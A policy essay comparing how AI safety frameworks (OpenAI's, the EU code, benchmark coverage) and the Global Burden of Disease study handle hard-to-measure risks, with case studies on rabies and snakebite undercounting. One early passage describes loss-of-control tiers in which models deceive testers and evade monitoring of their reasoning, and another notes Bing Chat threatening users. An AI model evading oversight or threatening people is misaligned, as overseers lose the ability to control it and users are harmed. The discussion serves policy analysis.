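Manipulation is the clearest case. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, in a new document, it listed harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, as a systemic risk. The models had changed by then, and OpenAI may have become more worried. But the law is the most likely explanation, because OpenAI wrote the new document to meet legal requirements and left manipulation out of the framework it calls the foundation.

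The EU code's listing of manipulation as a serious risk has changed less than one might hope. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three listed risks, but says its work on assessing manipulation is at an early stage and exploratory because the field is new. This explanation is odd, because OpenAI published a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023. OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it, which is reasonable for influence operations, since they depend on what users do with a model. Still, the EU code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI's published framework has none, though it is a summary and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more.

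Loss of control has tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. A model in the middle tier works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

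OpenAI has thus made the failure of its monitoring part of the definition of the highest danger. Testers can check for this by telling a model to evade the monitors and counting how often it succeeds, although this again measures only ability. OpenAI also says that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had. If it applied the same caution to loss of control, OpenAI could hold back a release because it doubted a model's honesty. The Research Categories in its framework don't provide for this. OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially, apart from the parts on AI self-improvement.

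The European Commission's code also tells developers to look beyond the four named risks, but OpenAI's public document lists only those four. The document doesn't explain whether the company considered and rejected other harms, such as damage to public mental health. So a broader rule about which risks to include added the hard-to-measure dangers that regulators had named, but it has not visibly added the slow harms that regulators left developers to identify.

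### What benchmark questions cover

Companies need tests to meet the code's requirements. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in common public benchmarks bear on each named risk. From the public documentation of five large developers, they chose five benchmarks that the companies often reported, leaving out those for pure coding and mathematics. They then added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

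Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, noting which of the code's 13 model abilities and nine tendencies each question tested. The team then had three AI models label the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the team used it to label the remaining questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The code doesn't specify which abilities and tendencies feed into which of the four risks, so the experts decided that themselves.

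| Risk named in the EU code | Matching labels | As a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation is misleading. Almost all of it comes from questions about social bias and questions about factual errors, which the team labelled as tests of hallucination. Only 642 questions, or about 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The team calculated these figures by adding up labels, and one question can carry several, so the percentages are not exact shares of questions.

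The figure for loss of control also overstates how much the benchmarks test for it. Of the 844 labels, 813 were for misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues found that most of the questions with that label tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. None of the benchmarks had questions about an AI evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, or automating AI research.

This doesn't prove that developers neglect what they can't measure, because a low count of exam questions is weak evidence of how much effort a danger receives. Hacking had a similarly tiny share, with 31 questions that directly tested it, yet AI companies test hacking thoroughly by other means. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests from groups such as METR and Apollo, but respond that these tests, often confidential, were not part of any standard public system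 of accountability.

The count dates from August 2025, and the later deception tests of Astra suggest that it is a poor guide to current practice. It still supports a narrower finding, that a company's scores on well-known exams don't show it has assessed loss of control. The team attributes the imbalance partly to "methodological convenience", which is plausible because writing 100,000 questions with known answers is much easier than writing one good test of whether a model is honest when nothing indicates that it is being watched.

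### The dispute over evidence

People disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they act, and that disagreement underlies these rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that demand too much evidence will systematically neglect certain risks. It gives several reasons why the existing evidence is a biased sample.

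Some effects are easier to study than others. For example, developers can readily train a language model not to insult a demographic group and easily check that the training worked, but the model may still make subtler associations about that group. Researchers did find this subtler bias and published studies of it. The example therefore shows that hard-to-measure harms may be discovered later, but it doesn't show that anyone ignored them after they were discovered.

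Another reason is that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in court. A company that follows this advice will have fewer documents about its products' dangers, whatever those dangers are, and would benefit from a framework that requires data before action is taken.

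In California, officials have cited a lack of evidence as a reason not to act. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had urged him to reject it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Statements like these support the claim about measurability, although a stated reason is not always the deciding one, and nobody can yet check how large the risk was.

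Supporters of a demanding standard argue that restrictions have drawbacks and that speculation is a weak basis for imposing them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly general AI because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a more moderate position. They want strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter measures in the meantime.

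That is close to what Casper and colleagues want. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents help identify the risks. They list 15 such measures and argue that governments can adopt them without first agreeing on which danger matters most.

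Bommasani's group likewise called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that it didn't specify what regulators should do about these measures. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since become more specific. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Most of this is also on the list of 15. Both camps acknowledge that the tobacco industry used uncertainty to delay regulation. They now disagree mainly about whether a call for more evidence will cause the same kind of delay for AI.

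SB 53 fits the common ground fairly well. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues credited the EU with nine of their 15 measures in full and the United States with only one, a government AI institute. Later that year, California enacted SB 53, whose requirements include risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The governor had rejected an earlier bill partly for lack of evidence, which SB 53 would help to gather. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence base for future regulation.

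Disclosure rules like these can only require companies to disclose evidence they have or could get. Companies probably have or could get plenty of evidence about slow harms, since they hold records of how people use their models over months and could study those records or let others do so. California's incident reports would miss most of this evidence, but the EU's monitoring duty might capture much of it. Hidden misalignment is harder to address this way because no company has a reliable test for it.

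## The Global Burden of Disease study and its rules for what to include

In the early 1990s, health officials also had to set priorities with good data on some dangers and almost none on others. The World Bank wanted to recommend packages of treatment and prevention for poor countries, so it needed to know how much harm each disease did. Nobody had estimated this for all the major diseases at once, so in 1991 Christopher Murray, an academic, and Alan Lopez of the World Health Organization (WHO) began the Global Burden of Disease study. Researchers have repeated and enlarged it many times since. They estimate the harm from a disease even when the data are poor, but they include a risk factor, such as smoking or polluted air, only when the data are good enough.

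Before the study, specialists had estimated the toll of each disease separately and tended to overestimate it. Murray and Lopez (2017) recall in *Measuring global health* that the separate estimates added up to far more deaths than could have occurred worldwide. Officials also usually set priorities by counting deaths, which gave little weight to illnesses that disable people without killing them. In *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework*, Lopez (2005) gives the examples of depression and diseases of the muscles and joints, which societies spend a lot on but which rank extremely low among causes of death.

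The founders also worried about diseases with no figures at all. Murray and Lopez write that too often "no estimate of a problem is interpreted as an estimate of no ...". Policy debates could then focus on popular or well-documented diseases while a bigger one went unnoticed. To prevent this, the founders published an estimate for everything on their list.

### How the study adds up death and illness

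To compare a disease that kills with one that disables, the researchers measure both in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs):

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

The Global Burden of Disease study calculates years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age. It now calculates years lived with disability by multiplying the number of people who have a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

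Suppose a heart condition kills 1,000 people in a country in one year, and each would have been expected to live another 20 years. Another 10,000 people live with the condition, which has a disability weight of 0.1. The total is 20,000 years of life lost and 1,000 years of disability, or 21,000 DALYs. Depression kills nobody directly, but 100,000 people in the country have it at an average weight of 0.3, which adds up to 30,000 DALYs. Depression therefore ranks above the heart condition in DALYs, though it would rank below it in a count of deaths.

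The idea had precedents. According to *Reliable direct measurement of causes of death in low- and middle-income countries*, a health assessment team in Ghana proposed combining early death and disability in 1981. Murray and Lopez applied the idea to the whole world, and the real figures for 1990 looked a lot like the invented example. These are the five largest causes in Lopez's account, in millions of years:

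| Cause | Years of life lost | Years lived with disability | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower respiratory infections | 108.6 | 4.3 | 112.9 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 94.4 | 5.2 | 99.6 |
| Conditions around birth | 82.7 | 9.6 | 92.3 |
| Depression | 0 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 41.6 | 5.1 | 46.7 |

Depression ranked fourth among the world's causes of disease burden, ahead of ischaemic heart disease, tuberculosis and measles, even though the study attributed no deaths to it, since it counted suicides under injuries. Depression caused more than a tenth of all disability, over twice as much as the next cause, iron-deficiency anaemia. Five of the ten leading causes of disability were psychiatric or neurological. In the rich market economies, depression ranked second, with 6.8% of all DALYs, according to an archived page from the US National Institute of Mental Health. The page's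 title quotes the conclusion that *the burden of psychiatric conditions has been heavily underestimated*. Because of these findings, WHO and many governments gave mental illness more attention, although funding for it stayed low.

In the same round of the study, *Global mortality, disability, and the contribution of risk factors* (Murray and Lopez, 1997) reported that developed regions had 11.6% of the world's disease burden but 90.2% of its health spending.

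Depression's exact rank changed with the study's methods and data. The first DALYs included two value judgements, counting a year of life for more at some ages than at others and a future year for less than a present one. Discounting the future shrinks the loss from a child's death, most of which lies decades ahead, so present illness looks larger by comparison. The researchers dropped both adjustments in the 2010 round, on the advice of philosophers and ethicists. When they recalculated the 1990 figures in that round, major depression ranked 15th instead of fourth. The change in values explains only part of this fall, because the researchers also had new data, new disability weights and a much longer list of diseases. A ranking by deaths alone would still have placed depression far below 15th.

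### An estimate for every disease on the list

Many countries have little or no data on many diseases, but the study still publishes figures for them. The researchers use data from other places to work out how a disease varies with measures such as income, schooling and vaccine coverage. They then apply that pattern to the country that lacks data, giving extra weight to what its neighbours report. They used 581 such measures in the 2016 round.

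The researchers express their uncertainty as a range. For *Global, regional, and national burden of chronic kidney disease, 1990–2017*, they estimated every quantity 1,000 times, varying the inputs within their margins of error, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. A country with little data therefore gets a wider range but is still included. Estimates of male life expectancy in 2000 were uncertain by 0.3 years either way for the United States and 3.5 years either way for Uganda.

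The deaths from all causes in a country must add up to its total deaths, so the researchers can't raise the estimate for one disease without lowering another. This solves the old problem of specialists' estimates adding up to more deaths than occurred.

The list of diseases and injuries is still a choice, and it has grown from 107 in the first round to 375 in the one published in October 2025. When the study's Scientific Council decides whether to report a disease separately, it considers the availability of data along with policy relevance, so measurability matters a little even in choosing what to list. Researchers also sometimes leave out an effect because they can't estimate it. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* does not include the possible impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on cancer, because the data were too limited to apply across countries.

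Death certificates cause a different problem, because many don't identify the underlying disease. "Heart failure", for example, is the last stage of several diseases. Researchers call such entries garbage codes. Counting these deaths under the recorded cause would understate deaths from the underlying diseases, most of all in the countries with the worst records.

So the researchers reassign these deaths to underlying diseases. Suppose a country records 1,000 deaths from heart failure, and better records suggest that among similar patients 60% had coronary disease, 25% had damage from high blood pressure and 15% had faulty valves. The researchers would add 600, 250 and 150 deaths to those three diseases and leave none under heart failure. The actual algorithms are more elaborate and differ between cause-of-death codes, but they serve the same purpose.

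This step can change the results a great deal, but for a time the published ranges did not reflect it. *Health disparities across the counties of Kenya and implications for policy makers*, from the 2016 round, reports that its intervals left out the uncertainty from correcting garbage codes and from the background measures. Estimates for a country with many vague death certificates and few surveys depend on both, so the ranges were probably too narrow for the countries where readers most needed a warning.

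### Risk factors must meet a test first

The researchers are much stricter about what makes people ill. *Global, regional, and national burden of motor neuron diseases 1990–2016* lists the conditions that a risk factor had to meet:

- There is enough evidence that the risk causes at least one disease or injury.
- There is evidence that the size of the effect holds beyond the people in the original studies.
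- There are enough data, and suitable methods, to estimate how exposed people are in each country.
- The risk is likely to matter for disease burden or for policy.

The study needs data on both exposure and effect because it can't calculate how much disease a risk causes without them. Suppose a fifth of a population breathes a pollutant that doubles the risk of a disease, and the disease causes 6 million DALYs a year. If an unexposed person has a relative risk of 1, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Without the pollutant it would be 1. The pollutant therefore accounts for 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or a sixth, of the disease, which is 1 million DALYs a year.

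The latest round still uses standard criteria to decide what to include. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 collaborators, 2025) added no new risk factors, but it added 50 pairs of an existing risk and a disease, including particulate air pollution and dementia, for a total of 676. It dropped two pairs, child wasting with malaria and heavy drinking with cancer of the nasopharynx, because they failed the criteria or overlapped with other outcomes.

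*Tobacco‐Attributable Burden of Early‐Onset Ischemic Heart Disease From 1990 to 2023* points out that the Global Burden of Disease study does not model electronic cigarettes as a separate exposure, so its estimates can't include any heart disease they cause. The paper doesn't explain why, but one reason is probably that heart disease can take decades to develop and few people have used e-cigarettes for that long. Any slow harm is harder to include under the study's criteria, because years must pass before anyone can estimate its effect. A risk that is missing from the study isn't necessarily neglected, though, since many governments have restricted e-cigarettes without waiting for a DALY figure.

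Until the latest round, the researchers had not linked schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, bulimia or conduct disorder to any risk factor, so they counted the illness but attributed none of it to anything a government could change. Across all diseases, the 88 risk factors account for 1.27 billion of the world's 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. The other 1.53 billion include both harm that nobody could have prevented and harm from causes that nobody has yet measured well enough, and the study can't separate the two.

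Air pollution suggests how large such a gap can be. It was the smallest of the ten risk factors in the first study, at 0.5% of all DALYs in 1990. In the 2023 figures, particulate pollution ranks second among specific risk factors, behind high blood pressure. The air can't have worsened enough to explain that. Pollution rose in rank partly because childhood infections and hunger, which used to dominate, have declined. But much of the rise must come from better exposure data, a longer list of diseases linked to pollution and the inclusion of smoke from household fuel. If so, the early figures badly understated a slow harm, even though it had met the study's criteria for inclusion from the beginning.

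The researchers have good reason to be stricter about including risk factors than diseases. Every death has a cause, so deaths from all causes must add up to the total number of deaths, which limits how wrong the disease estimates can be. Estimates for risk factors have no such limit, because one fatal heart attack can be attributed to both smoking and high blood pressure. A suspected risk may also turn out to be harmless, so a list that included every suspected risk would be very long and many of its entries would be wrong.

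The strict rule can hide uncertainty from readers. A disease with poor data gets a wide range, which at least shows that the estimate is uncertain, but a risk that fails the criteria gets no range at all. Murray and Lopez concede that decisions about which pairs to include can change the results substantially and that the usual intervals do not reflect them. Similarly, they note that assuming a disease doesn't occur in some country affects the estimates as much as any data could, yet readers can't see how uncertain that assumption is.

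OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable resembles the study's rule for risk factors, but the study also counts cases of disease whatever their cause. If the researchers leave out a chemical that causes kidney disease, the people it makes sick still appear in the kidney disease figures, and an unexplained rise could lead someone to look for the cause. AI companies keep no comparable total of the harm their models do.

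### Star ratings for weak evidence

Passing the entry test doesn't make the evidence strong. Since 2022 the researchers have had a way to show how strong it is. Zheng, Afshin and colleagues (2022), in *The Burden of Proof studies*, ask how small the effect of a risk could be and still fit the available studies. They pool the studies, estimate how risk changes with exposure and widen the uncertainty when the studies disagree. For a harmful risk they then take the low edge of that uncertainty, the 5th percentile, and average it over the levels of exposure that are common in the data. The result is a deliberately cautious figure, which they convert into one to five stars. They rated 180 pairs:

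| Rating | Cautious estimate of the added risk | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One star | Possibly none | 40 |
| Two stars | Up to 15% | 72 |
| Three stars | 15% to 50% | 46 |
| Four stars | 50% to 85% | 14 |
| Five stars | More than 85% | 8 |

(The thresholds differ for things that protect people, such as eating vegetables.)

The link between smoking and lung cancer received five stars, although estimates of the effect's size varied widely across the 78 studies. For someone who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years, the central estimate was five times a non-smoker's risk, with a range from under twice to 15 times. The cautious figure, averaged over common levels of smoking, was still an increase of 107%. For unprocessed red meat and heart disease, the central estimate was a 12% higher risk at 100 grams a day, and the cautious figure was an increase of 1%, which was barely enough for two stars.

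The stars accompany the standard estimates. According to *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, from the 2021 round, one purpose is to identify risks that seem to have a large effect but rest on inconsistent evidence, so that they will be studied further. This is more useful than simply including or excluding a risk when the evidence is weak, because the study can include an estimate with a public warning that it might be wrong.

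The ratings also combine the strength of the evidence with the size of the effect, which a health minister would want to know separately. Studies agree closely that vegetables protect against heart disease, but the benefit is modest, about 12% on the cautious estimate, so the pair gets two stars. Red meat also gets two stars, but because it may do almost no harm to the heart. The stars also don't reflect how many people are exposed, even though a small added risk for billions of people can do more damage than a large one for a few thousand.

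*The health effects associated with physical, sexual and psychological gender-based violence* applied the method only to pairs with at least three published studies. In the 2021 round, the researchers rated no occupational risks, and in the latest round they used the method for 256 of the 676 pairs. A new danger with only two studies, however worrying, would get no star rating, which a hasty reader could mistake for a low score.

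The researchers normally include the disagreement between studies in the published range for each effect, with the one exception of tobacco. They leave it out there because of concerns raised in the previous round about how people would interpret the resulting wide ranges when making policy. The concern is understandable, since a tobacco company's lawyers could exploit a range that runs from a small effect to an enormous one. But the exception also means that the ranges for tobacco and for other risks are no longer comparable, and that expectations about how officials would react influenced how much doubt the researchers reported.

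Some critics of the method are scientists who study diet. *Unacceptable use of substandard metrics in policy decisions*, which opposes policies that would sharply cut the consumption of animal foods, questions modelling choices such as forcing the risk curve to only rise or only fall. Aravkin, McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) responded to a separate critique in *Reply to: Concerns about the Burden of Proof studies*. They defended the approach as a way to avoid stronger assumptions, such as that each extra unit of exposure multiplies the risk by the same amount.

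### When a modelled figure passes for a count

Byass and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the whole study after its 2010 round. In *Reflections on the Global Burden of Disease 2010 Estimates*, they reminded users that "estimates are estimates, and not measurements". They accepted that complex estimation is necessary while so much data is missing, especially from poorer places, but argued that in the long term nothing can substitute for properly counting the world's people.

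Rabies shows how a modelled figure can go wrong. *The global burden of disease study 2013: What does it mean for the NTDs?*, a review of that round's figures on neglected tropical diseases, describes two rabies deaths listed for Australia, a country considered free of rabies. It also describes five deaths listed for the United Kingdom in 2013, though the country had recorded only four since 2000, all of them people bitten by dogs abroad. The model had used data from other countries, and nothing in it set the estimate to zero where zero was correct. The review describes these errors as negligible for the world total but relevant for national figures, and suggests fixing some countries' estimates at zero. That would correct the rabies figure for Australia, but it would be dangerous in a country that reports no cases because nobody looks for them.

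Borrowing data from other populations is riskiest when they differ most from the population being estimated. *Reliable direct measurement of causes of death* objects that the study's equations draw mostly on populations in high-income countries. If people there die of different things at a given age than people elsewhere, or for different reasons, the equations will apply that pattern where it doesn't hold.

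Critics also worry that a complete set of figures will discourage governments from collecting their own. A finance minister who can download an estimate of the country's malaria deaths may see less reason to pay for death registration. Murray and Lopez reply that the study now grades the availability and quality of data, which should help governments and donors see where new collection is most needed. The latest round used more than 310,000 data sources, about 30% of them new, but many of those sources would exist without the study, so we can't tell from these figures whether it has led countries to collect more data or less.

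Disability weights have drawn even more argument. Panels of health experts set the first ones, and since 2010 the researchers have based them on surveys of the public. People in either group may underrate a condition they have never had. The weights also cover only the loss of health, so losing a job or a marriage because of a disease adds nothing to its weight. The weights for heavily stigmatized conditions are probably too low for this reason. But in 2005 Lopez complained that critics had written a great deal about the weights and relatively little about the vast uncertainty in the basic data on who was ill, especially in Africa. He considered that uncertainty far more consequential.

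The researchers' most practical response has been to publish their sources and methods. For the first study, they released neither the primary data nor the spreadsheets. Public debate later led to the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), which the study has followed since its 2015 round. The researchers document each source, keep a searchable catalogue online and post the code for each step. GATHER also requires them to list any data they excluded as outliers and explain why.

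A critic can now find out whether a country's figure comes from a survey there or from a model fitted to data from neighbouring countries. That answers the charge that modelled numbers are mistaken for data, at least for readers who check, though few will. Rerunning the whole analysis takes a high-performance computing cluster, which most health ministries don't have.

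## Rabies and snakebite: deaths that missed the official count

The first Global Burden of Disease study left rabies off its list of diseases, and when researchers later ranked it by DALYs, it came 86th. *Estimating human rabies mortality in the United Republic of Tanzania* (Cleaveland, Fèvre and colleagues, 2002) argued that this rank was certainly too low because it relied on officially reported cases. Official reports miss most rabies deaths in Africa and Asia and most snakebite deaths in India. Researchers have since estimated the missing deaths from both causes, so we can check whether governments and health agencies paid more attention once they had better numbers.

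People usually catch rabies from the bite of an infected dog. A course of vaccine soon after the bite prevents the disease, but once symptoms appear the victim dies. In *Difficulties in estimating the human burden of canine rabies*, Taylor, Hampson and colleagues (2017) describe a "cycle of neglect" that starts with these deaths. Most victims are poor, many live far from a clinic, and hospitals can do little once they fall ill, so more than three-quarters die at home.

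The national count includes few of these deaths. Families may blame sorcery, and health workers may mistake rabies for cerebral malaria. Even a correct diagnosis can fail to reach the national government. India's government recorded 274 rabies deaths in 2005, although just 22 hospitals had recorded 728 cases in 2002.

When deaths go uncounted, officials see a small problem and spend little on it. *Estimating the Global Burden of Endemic Canine Rabies* (Hampson, Coudeville and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost of rabies at $8.6 billion a year, mostly from early deaths and from treating bites. Vaccinating dogs is the most effective way to prevent human deaths, but it made up less than 1.5% of that total, and laboratory surveillance made up about 0.01%, or less than $1 million a year. People keep dying because so few dogs are vaccinated, and the official count stays low because little is spent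 on reporting.

These spending figures fit the loop, but they don't show that the low count caused the low spending. Hampson and colleagues mention another cause. Many developing countries left rabies control to the private sector, and rabies then received less attention than livestock diseases that cost more money. In sub-Saharan Africa, this shift to the private sector was partly due to structural adjustment programmes (economic reforms tied to international loans). An accurate death count might not have changed how little attention rabies received.

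### Estimating rabies deaths from dog bites

Cleaveland and colleagues started from dog bites because people report them much more often than rabies deaths. People bitten by a dog that might be rabid have a strong reason to go to a hospital that has the vaccine. The team worked in 24 villages in the Mara Region of north-west Tanzania, where an education programme had raised awareness of rabies. Records from hospitals and veterinary offices showed 103.9 bites by suspected rabid dogs per 100,000 people a year.

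The team then worked out how many such bites would end in death. Using the central value for each step, the calculation runs as follows:

1. At the Mara rate, Tanzania's 30.9 million people would suffer about 32,100 bites by suspected rabid dogs a year.
2. Laboratories confirmed rabies in 17 of 25 suspect dogs, or 68%. That leaves about 21,800 bites by dogs that really had rabies.
3. Hospitals gave at least one dose of vaccine to 56.3% of the bite victims they saw. The team assumed that everyone who got a dose survived, which leaves about 9,540 people at risk.
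4. An untreated victim's chance of developing rabies depends on where the dog bit. Averaged over all bites it is 16.4%, which gives about 1,570 deaths.

The last step combines local records of where dogs bit people with older studies of untreated victims, mostly from Europe and Asia:

| Site of bite | Share of bites | Chance of rabies if untreated | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
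| Head or neck | 7.0% | 45% | 3.2% |
| Arm or hand | 38.4% | 27.5% | 10.6% |
| Trunk | 6.0% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Leg | 48.6% | 5% | 2.4% |

Cleaveland and colleagues ran the calculation 3,000 times, drawing each uncertain value at random from a plausible range. The average was 1,499 deaths a year, with a 95% range of 891 to 2,238. Tanzania had officially reported an average of 10.8 a year between 1990 and 1996, so the estimate was about 139 times the official figure.

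Much of that ratio depends on the bite rate in 24 villages. When the team instead used Tanzania's national bite records, which showed only 12.5 bites per 100,000 people, the estimate fell to 193 deaths, still 18 times the official figure. Even at that lower bite rate, the official figure could be right only if fewer than 12% of suspect dogs had rabies, and studies in Kenya, Swaziland and Zimbabwe had found between 36% and 58%. The conclusion that Tanzania missed most of its rabies deaths is therefore much more certain than the estimate of 1,499.

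Later fieldwork supports this reading. Researchers in four Tanzanian districts traced bite victims, including people who had never gone to a clinic. Taylor and colleagues report that this work found between 0.8 and 2.4 rabies deaths per 100,000 people a year between 2002 and 2009. Even the lowest of these rates is about 20 times the official rate in the 1990s, which was 0.041, though all are below Cleaveland's main estimate of 4.9. Mara may have been unusually bad, since *The need to improve access to rabies post-exposure vaccines* found that recorded bites ranged from under 4 to over 120 per 100,000 across Tanzanian districts.

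Closer surveillance has continued to find deaths. *Comparative effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of policies for provisioning rabies post-exposure vaccines* reports 82 rabies deaths in four Tanzanian regions between 2019 and 2024, or about 14 a year, which is more than the whole country used to report.

### The global figure and its rivals

Hampson and colleagues applied a similar chain of probabilities to every country where dogs still spread rabies. They estimated about 59,000 deaths a year, with a 95% range of 25,000 to 159,000. The range is wide because most countries lack data for several steps. For example, the team knew of only one study that measured how often people bitten by rabid animals got treatment.

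They inferred the treatment rate from official reports instead. Suppose one in ten untreated bite victims would die, and a country reports one rabies death for every 100 people treated. The one death implies ten untreated victims, so 100 of 110 victims, or 91%, got treatment. This works only if reports miss the same share of deaths as treatments. Reports probably miss a larger share of deaths, because most victims die at home while clinics give the vaccine. This would make the method overstate the share of victims treated and understate how many died.

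The Global Burden of Disease study estimated only 26,400 rabies deaths for 2010. Hampson and colleagues argue that it relied on official records, which miss most of the deaths. *Rabies elimination research* reports that the study's later estimates fell further, to 13,300 for 2016. WHO still describes the true burden as uncertain, and attributes the differences between models to poor surveillance data as well as different methods.

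Some of Hampson's co-authors worked for Sanofi Pasteur and Merial, which sold rabies vaccines, and others worked for the Global Alliance for Rabies Control, which campaigns against the disease. They had reasons to prefer a high number, though they published their data and code. An independent survey in India gives their estimate some support. It found about 12,700 deaths in 2005 from furious rabies, the form with the most recognisable symptoms, while Hampson's model gave 20,800 for all forms in India. The survey couldn't reliably identify the paralytic form, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

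### Asking families how someone died

That survey, the Million Death Study, also changed what was known about snakebite. In 1869, Joseph Fayrer of the Indian Medical Service counted 11,416 snakebite deaths in about half of British India. In 2008, government hospitals in all but six Indian states reported only 1,364. *Snakebite Mortality in India* (Mohapatra, Warrell and colleagues, 2011) used the survey to estimate the true number of deaths.

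Most deaths in rural India happen at home without a doctor, so nobody certifies the cause. The Million Death Study uses verbal autopsy, in which field workers ask the family how the person died and doctors judge the cause from the answers. The study built on an existing system for counting births and deaths. The 1991 census divided India into roughly a million areas of about 1,000 people each, and in 1993 the Registrar General chose 6,671 of them at random. Field workers visited all 1.1 million homes in these areas.

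From 2002, trained field workers without medical backgrounds returned every six months to ask relatives standard questions about each death and write down the story in the local language. Two doctors separately read each report and chose the most likely underlying cause. If they disagreed, each reconsidered the case without knowing who the other was, and a third doctor settled any remaining disagreement.

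The doctors attributed 562 of 122,848 deaths between 2001 and 2003 to snakebite, or 0.47% after adjustment for how the areas were chosen. Applying that share to the United Nations estimate of 9.8 million deaths in India in 2005 gives about 46,000 snakebite deaths. The published figure is 45,900, with a 99% range of 40,900 to 50,900. This is about 34 times the hospital figure for 2008, although the missing states account for a little of the gap.

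Snakebite suits verbal autopsy because families remember it clearly. When separate teams re-interviewed a sample of families, they found nine snakebite deaths, seven of which the original survey had identified. That suggests a sensitivity of 78%, but nine deaths are too few to be confident. Some errors would make the estimate of snakebite deaths too low. For example, kraits can bite sleeping people without waking them, so a family may never know that a snake was involved. Verbal autopsy works less well for rabies, because relatives may not mention a dog bite from weeks earlier unless the interviewer asks.

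In *Trends in snakebite deaths in India from 2000 to 2019*, Suraweera, Warrell and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with 611,483 deaths, about five times as many as before. They estimated that snakebite killed an average of 58,000 people a year over the two decades, or 1.2 million in total. An Indian had roughly a 1 in 250 chance of dying from snakebite before age 70.

Their comparison with official records found that only about a fifth of the victims between 2003 and 2015 died in a hospital, and that the government's reports included only about a tenth of those. The official count therefore included about 2% of all snakebite deaths. If every victim had reached a hospital, many would have survived, but with reporting that poor, the government would still have missed most of those who died. The official count was low because of failures inside the health system as well as the remoteness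 of the victims.

### What changed for snakebite

WHO's earlier estimate of global snakebite deaths was about as high as the new estimate for India alone. Suraweera and colleagues write that the Indian figure prompted WHO to revise its total. By 2020, WHO's estimate was 81,000 to 138,000 deaths a year.

The Indian estimate's effect on policy is less clear. In 2013, two years after it came out, WHO removed snakebite from the top category of its list of neglected tropical diseases. WHO restored it in 2017 and launched a strategy in 2019 to halve snakebite deaths by 2030. *Global mortality of snakebite envenoming between 1990 and 2019* attributes the return to shortages of antivenom and to advocacy by researchers and international charities.

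Snakebite was demoted in 2013 despite a better count of its deaths, so the count alone was not enough to win attention. The estimate may still have been necessary, because campaigners could make a stronger case with a global toll near 100,000 than with one below 50,000. Attention came when antivenom supplies ran short, which gave WHO a specific problem to solve. The invention of a treatment can't explain the timing, since doctors already had antivenom that prevented most deaths.

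India has since adopted a national action plan for snakebite, but its official count is still far too low. Village health workers now report suspected bites to a national online system, and doctors report likely cases and deaths. *Implementing Interventions Under "National Action Plan for Snakebite Envenoming (NAPSE) in India"* reports more than 120,000 cases and 370 deaths for 2024. That is less than 1% of the deaths expected from Suraweera and colleagues' work. About 3.2% of patients died in the hospital studies they reviewed, which would mean about 3,800 deaths among the reported cases alone. The true number may be lower because hospitals see the worst bites, but the system probably misses most deaths even among the bites it records.

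Officials are trying to fill the gap by training staff and collecting records from other departments, such as those that handle compensation claims. *ICMR task force project* (Menon, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) describes the Indian Council of Medical Research's plan for its own survey of snakebite deaths, injuries and costs. Efforts to count snakebites therefore increased after the estimates, though the routine count remains poor.

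Suraweera and colleagues recommended that India make snakebite a notifiable disease, which would require clinics and hospitals to report it. Experience with rabies suggests that such a rule achieves little by itself. Most countries where dogs spread rabies already require cases to be reported, but Taylor and colleagues found that governments often don't enforce this. The rule would also miss people who die at home, so India would still need household surveys to count them.

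### What changed for rabies

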